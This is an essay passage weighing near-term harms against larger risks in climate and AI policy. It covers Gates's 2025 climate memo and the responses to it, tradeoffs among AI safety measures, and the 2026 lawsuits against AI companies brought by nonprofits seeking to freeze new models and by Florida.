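However, the best measure for one aim is rarely the best for the other. A filter on a coal plant's chimney can save lives immediately, but the plant emits as much carbon dioxide as before. Some filters add slightly to warming, because they remove sulfur particles that reflect sunlight. A town with a limited budget might have to choose between buying the filter to protect people's lungs and closing the plant to protect the climate.

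### Where the aims conflict

Bill Gates, who has spent billions of dollars on both clean energy and global health, made a distraction argument about climate change in October 2025. His memo *Three tough truths about climate* was addressed to people preparing for that year's UN climate summit in Brazil. Gates called climate change a serious problem that would hurt the poorest countries most, but said it would not end humanity. He argued that a "doomsday" outlook was making campaigners focus too much on near-term emissions targets, at the expense of measures that would do more for people in a warming world. He wanted governments to judge climate spending by how much it improved human welfare, and to protect their budgets for health and farming.

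The economist Jeffrey Sachs replied that the world did not have to choose between tackling poverty and tackling climate change, because it could afford to do both. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer worried that opponents of climate policy would misuse the memo, whatever Gates intended. President Trump soon presented it as an admission that Gates had been wrong about climate change, a reading Gates rejected.

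Gates also told reporters that he would accept another tenth of a degree of warming in return for the end of malaria. The moral comparison is reasonable, since malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, but no funder faces that choice. The UN climate panel's best estimate is that roughly 220 billion tons of carbon dioxide cause a tenth of a degree of warming. At $40 a ton, avoiding those emissions would cost almost $9 trillion, while the world spends about $4 billion a year on fighting malaria. Most of the $9 trillion would come from energy companies and their customers, who would not otherwise have spent it on fighting malaria.

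The two concerns do compete for money within a foreign aid budget. Rich countries often count help with clean energy as aid, and several were cutting aid in 2025. A minister with $100 million left can spend it on solar power or on vaccines. Sachs is right about what the world as a whole could afford, but the minister's budget is already fixed. Gates's argument is strongest for aid spending and much weaker as a reason for rich countries to cut their own emissions more slowly.

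Delay causes another conflict, as in Barnett's objection to a long pause in AI. More money would not resolve it, because the pause would take away time that the patients need.

Safety measures can also work against each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* holds that this is a bigger problem between two large dangers than between a large danger and an everyday harm. For example, keeping the most powerful models in a few hands makes them harder for terrorists to get but gives more power to whoever holds them.

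According to that essay, halting the development of more powerful AI would reduce the risk of extinction and also give society time to deal with job losses and bias. Fixing those problems one at a time would not prevent extinction, and might make people more comfortable with building dangerous systems. This asymmetry is real if extinction is a serious possibility. But a halt would not help people whom existing systems have already harmed, and it would have the same drawbacks as any other delay.

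### A lawsuit that uses both concerns

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco in November 2026, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. Their complaint cites both the harm AI systems have already done, including cyberattacks, and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity. The nonprofits argue that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

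Swenson describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer organizations, and most are not groups one would expect to put extinction first. One of them, Public Citizen, spent the autumn of 2025 on a model law to protect children from manipulative chatbots, a tracker of state laws on AI in health insurance decisions, and complaints about bias in a chatbot used by the federal government. A year later, its announcement of the lawsuit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline.

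For these groups, warnings of catastrophe became another argument against companies they were already fighting. The two concerns reinforced each other, which counts against the theory that such warnings mainly serve the industry. A group can treat a company's warning as evidence of danger without accepting the company's solution. Public Citizen still distrusts the companies' motives. Common Dreams quotes JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on AI policy, urging lawmakers to be skeptical when the companies warn of AI cyberattacks and then propose remedies that would enrich them.

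Legal action over present harms has also continued. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general called it the first such lawsuit by a state, as quoted in Fortune (2026). Florida alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, causes addiction, and collects children's data without proper parental oversight.

The two lawsuits seek different remedies. A freeze on new models would leave the version of ChatGPT that Florida complains about in use, and companies could add new safeguards for children and still build something more dangerous. Public Citizen also has a limited number of lawyers, and any who work on the freeze have less time for cases like Florida's.
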